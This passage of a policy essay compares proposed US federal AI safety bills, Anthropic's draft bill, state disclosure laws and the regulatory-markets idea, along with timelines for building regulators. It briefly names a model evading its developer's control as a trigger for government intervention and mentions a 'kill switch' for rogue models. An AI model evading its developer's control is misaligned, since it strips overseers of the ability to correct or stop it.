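The report's four less urgent tasks are reducing the burden on companies, protecting whistleblowers, finding a better filter than computing power, and securing the regulator's information and staff. California has already legislated on whistleblowers, but two of the three urgent tasks are still largely undone.

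### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three current bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and leave stronger state laws in place. The bills differ mainly in who would test models and what would happen to one that did badly.

Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, is the closest to drug approval because a developer would need the government's permission before releasing an advanced model. At present a developer can lawfully skip the government's tests, so the bill would change more than Hashim and colleagues suggest when they describe it as in effect formalising the Trump administration's current approach.

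The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. The models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed too dangerous. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Neither of the other bills deals directly with the pace of development.

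Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, though the government could still block a dangerous model. It grew out of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte turned the draft's core into a bill within seven weeks, which is very fast for Congress.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act |
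|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | A regulator able to judge each application | Enough government evaluators to work inside every covered company | A regulator able to recognise a dangerous model without binding standards |
| Outside verifiers | Independent organisations evaluate models | Government staff do the main testing | Independent organisations evaluate models |
| Liability | Existing law | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Existing law, unless Congress also passes Trahan's separate CLAIM Act |
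| Reach over firms | Approval before release | Tests before internal use or release, and limits on the pace of development | Power to block dangerous models |

MONITOR and FRONTIER both assume that enough competent verifiers will exist, which is far from certain. SAFE avoids that problem but needs far more officials. Putting 20 evaluators in each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 120 people, probably more than AISI's whole technical staff. The evaluators would work beside the same engineers every day and might come to see problems the way the company does. The NRC limits this risk by moving its resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years. An AI agency could rotate its evaluators much sooner.

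The SAFE draft's timetable also partly reconciles the two sides. Most of its duties would start after 18 months, which gives the agency time to hire, but the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes this as a targeted power for a "serious and immediate danger". Using an emergency power sensibly is easier than approving every model, because officials only have to recognise extreme cases. But until the agency had staff and standards, using the power could easily lead to another episode like Fable's.

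Whether federal law should override state law has been one of the main obstacles to a deal. The July version of FRONTIER would have created uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so many state laws. Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

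Industry groups also object to the audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes the trade association NetChoice, which is worried about developers' trade secrets. The same article puts the penalty in the earlier bipartisan proposal at $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a large developer would care far more about the power to block a model than about the fine.

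### Anthropic's narrower veto

Anthropic has written its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

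Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of this kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The draft would also displace some state AI laws. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and said it reflected proposals the company had publicly supported since June.

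Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the July version of FRONTIER. He argues that the draft could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "imminent". If a model had a one in twenty chance of enabling a $20 billion attack next year, the expected damage would be $1 billion, but a judge might well decide that nothing was imminent. By the time an attack was clearly imminent, criminals might already have the model.

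The best argument for a high threshold is that it would prevent arbitrary orders. Officials would have to name a danger and show that it met a test written in law, which nobody did publicly in June. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want a high threshold, because the government switched off its products. Congress could protect developers without setting the threshold so high, by requiring written reasons and a quick appeal.

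### Disclosure without permission

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how opinion has moved since 2023 from licensing towards a milder rule requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. California's experience contributed to the change. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the state bills that followed focused on transparency and dropped some of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, such as liability for developers.

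California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation.

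New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state is also setting up an office to oversee developers, so even a fairly light law can create some of the expertise that a licensing agency would need.

A disclosure law needs fewer institutions than a licensing law. No official has to decide whether a model is safe enough, and researchers, journalists and customers can read the reports and criticise a weak framework. The state can also easily make a case against a developer that breaks its own published rules. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

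Under a disclosure rule, a company can tell the truth about a dangerous model and still release it. If its framework allowed the release, it could publish an accurate report on the model's hacking ability and put the weights online the same day. Disclosure also helps only if somebody can check the report, and the published version may leave out the details needed to do so. In its letter, ARI therefore asks for mandatory evaluations and binding standards as well as transparency.

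### A market for regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed another alternative in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They think governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. Under their plan, the government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to choose one of these regulators and pay for its services.

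For self-driving cars, for example, the government might allow no more than one death per 200 million miles. One private regulator might require certain sensors, while another might monitor every car remotely. They would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw a regulator's licence if the companies it regulated exceeded the limit. Unlike ordinary auditors, who check companies against somebody else's rules, these private regulators would also write the rules.

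Companies might choose the most lenient regulator, as American banks could once do by changing their charters. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch this by measuring regulators' results. That could work for cars, because crashes are common enough to count. It is much less convincing for catastrophes, because a strict regulator and a careless one would have the same record until the first catastrophe happened.

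The government would also need its own experts to tell good private regulators from bad ones, though perhaps fewer than a licensing agency that tested every model. It would likewise need experts to judge the independent verifiers in MONITOR and FRONTIER.

### Would existing law be enough?

Guha and colleagues are wary of rushing into heavy regulation of any kind. They warn that a rule may not address the harm that led politicians to propose it. A licence for very large models, for instance, does nothing about a small program that unfairly rejects job applicants. They also point out that the goals of AI regulation conflict. Keeping weights private makes misuse harder, but it also stops outside researchers from examining the model.

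They also identify practical problems: which agency would be in charge, how to keep the scope from growing, and what standards to use when experts disagree. A bill limited to catastrophic risks avoids much of the mismatch they describe, and all three current bills put the Commerce Department in charge. But under MONITOR and SAFE, someone would still have to write standards that don't yet exist, and a future Congress could extend either law to ordinary models.

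Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, policy analysts who favour light regulation, attacked licensing more directly in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023). They argue that it would slow innovation, protect large companies from competition and weaken the United States against foreign rivals. They would rely on existing tools, such as consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts, and add new rules only where these prove inadequate.

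Existing tools suit many AI products well. A regulator can order a recall of cars with faulty AI software, and an employer that discriminates breaks the law whether or not it used a computer. These tools are much weaker against the dangers the bills address. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it, and a court can't make a bankrupt company pay for a catastrophe. Consumer protection officials have no general right to test a model before its release.

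Their argument about competition is stronger. A licence could slow American developers while Chinese ones continued to publish the weights of powerful models. But China already reviews chatbots before they reach the public, and the American bills target only the most advanced models. A review of a few weeks would probably cost a leading developer much less than years of drug trials cost a pharmaceutical company.

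### How long is there to build them?

Other industries took years, and sometimes decades, to build the institutions that AI now lacks.

| Institution | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's testing | Launch in November 2023 | More than 30 models tested by spring 2026 | About 2½ years |
| EU rules for sensitive uses of AI | AI Act in force in August 2024 | Rules due to start in December 2027 | Over 3 years |
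| INPO's authority over utilities | Founding in 1979 | Stronger powers in the mid-1980s | About 5 years |
| NRC rules for new types of reactor | Law of early 2019 | Final rule in March 2026 | About 7 years |
| Proof that drugs work | Safety veto in 1938 | Law of 1962 | 24 years |
| NRC inspections graded by risk | Agency opens in 1975 | New system in 2000 | 25 years |

Some forecasters think there is much less time for AI. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, updated its forecasts on 10 November 2026. All the forecasters who contributed to the update think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Sentinel, another forecasting group, expects superhuman AI in about 2028. If either forecast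 is right, an institution that takes as long to grow as AISI did would be ready too late or only just in time.

These forecasts could easily be wrong. Epoch AI reported in November that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task drawn from Epoch's own work. The slow cases in the table may also be a poor guide to how fast institutions can develop, because nobody in 1975 thought the NRC had only two years to improve its inspections. INPO opened within a year of Three Mile Island, though it took longer to gain real authority. A government that took the forecasts seriously could hire faster, and AI could do some of the agency's work.

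The timetable therefore matters as much as the choice of bill. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a "kill switch" for AI models that go rogue, so an emergency power might win votes more easily than a full licensing system. But if Congress passed the SAFE draft in March 2027, most of its duties would not begin until September 2028. During those 18 months, officials could order a developer to halt a model but would probably still need the developer's permission to test it.
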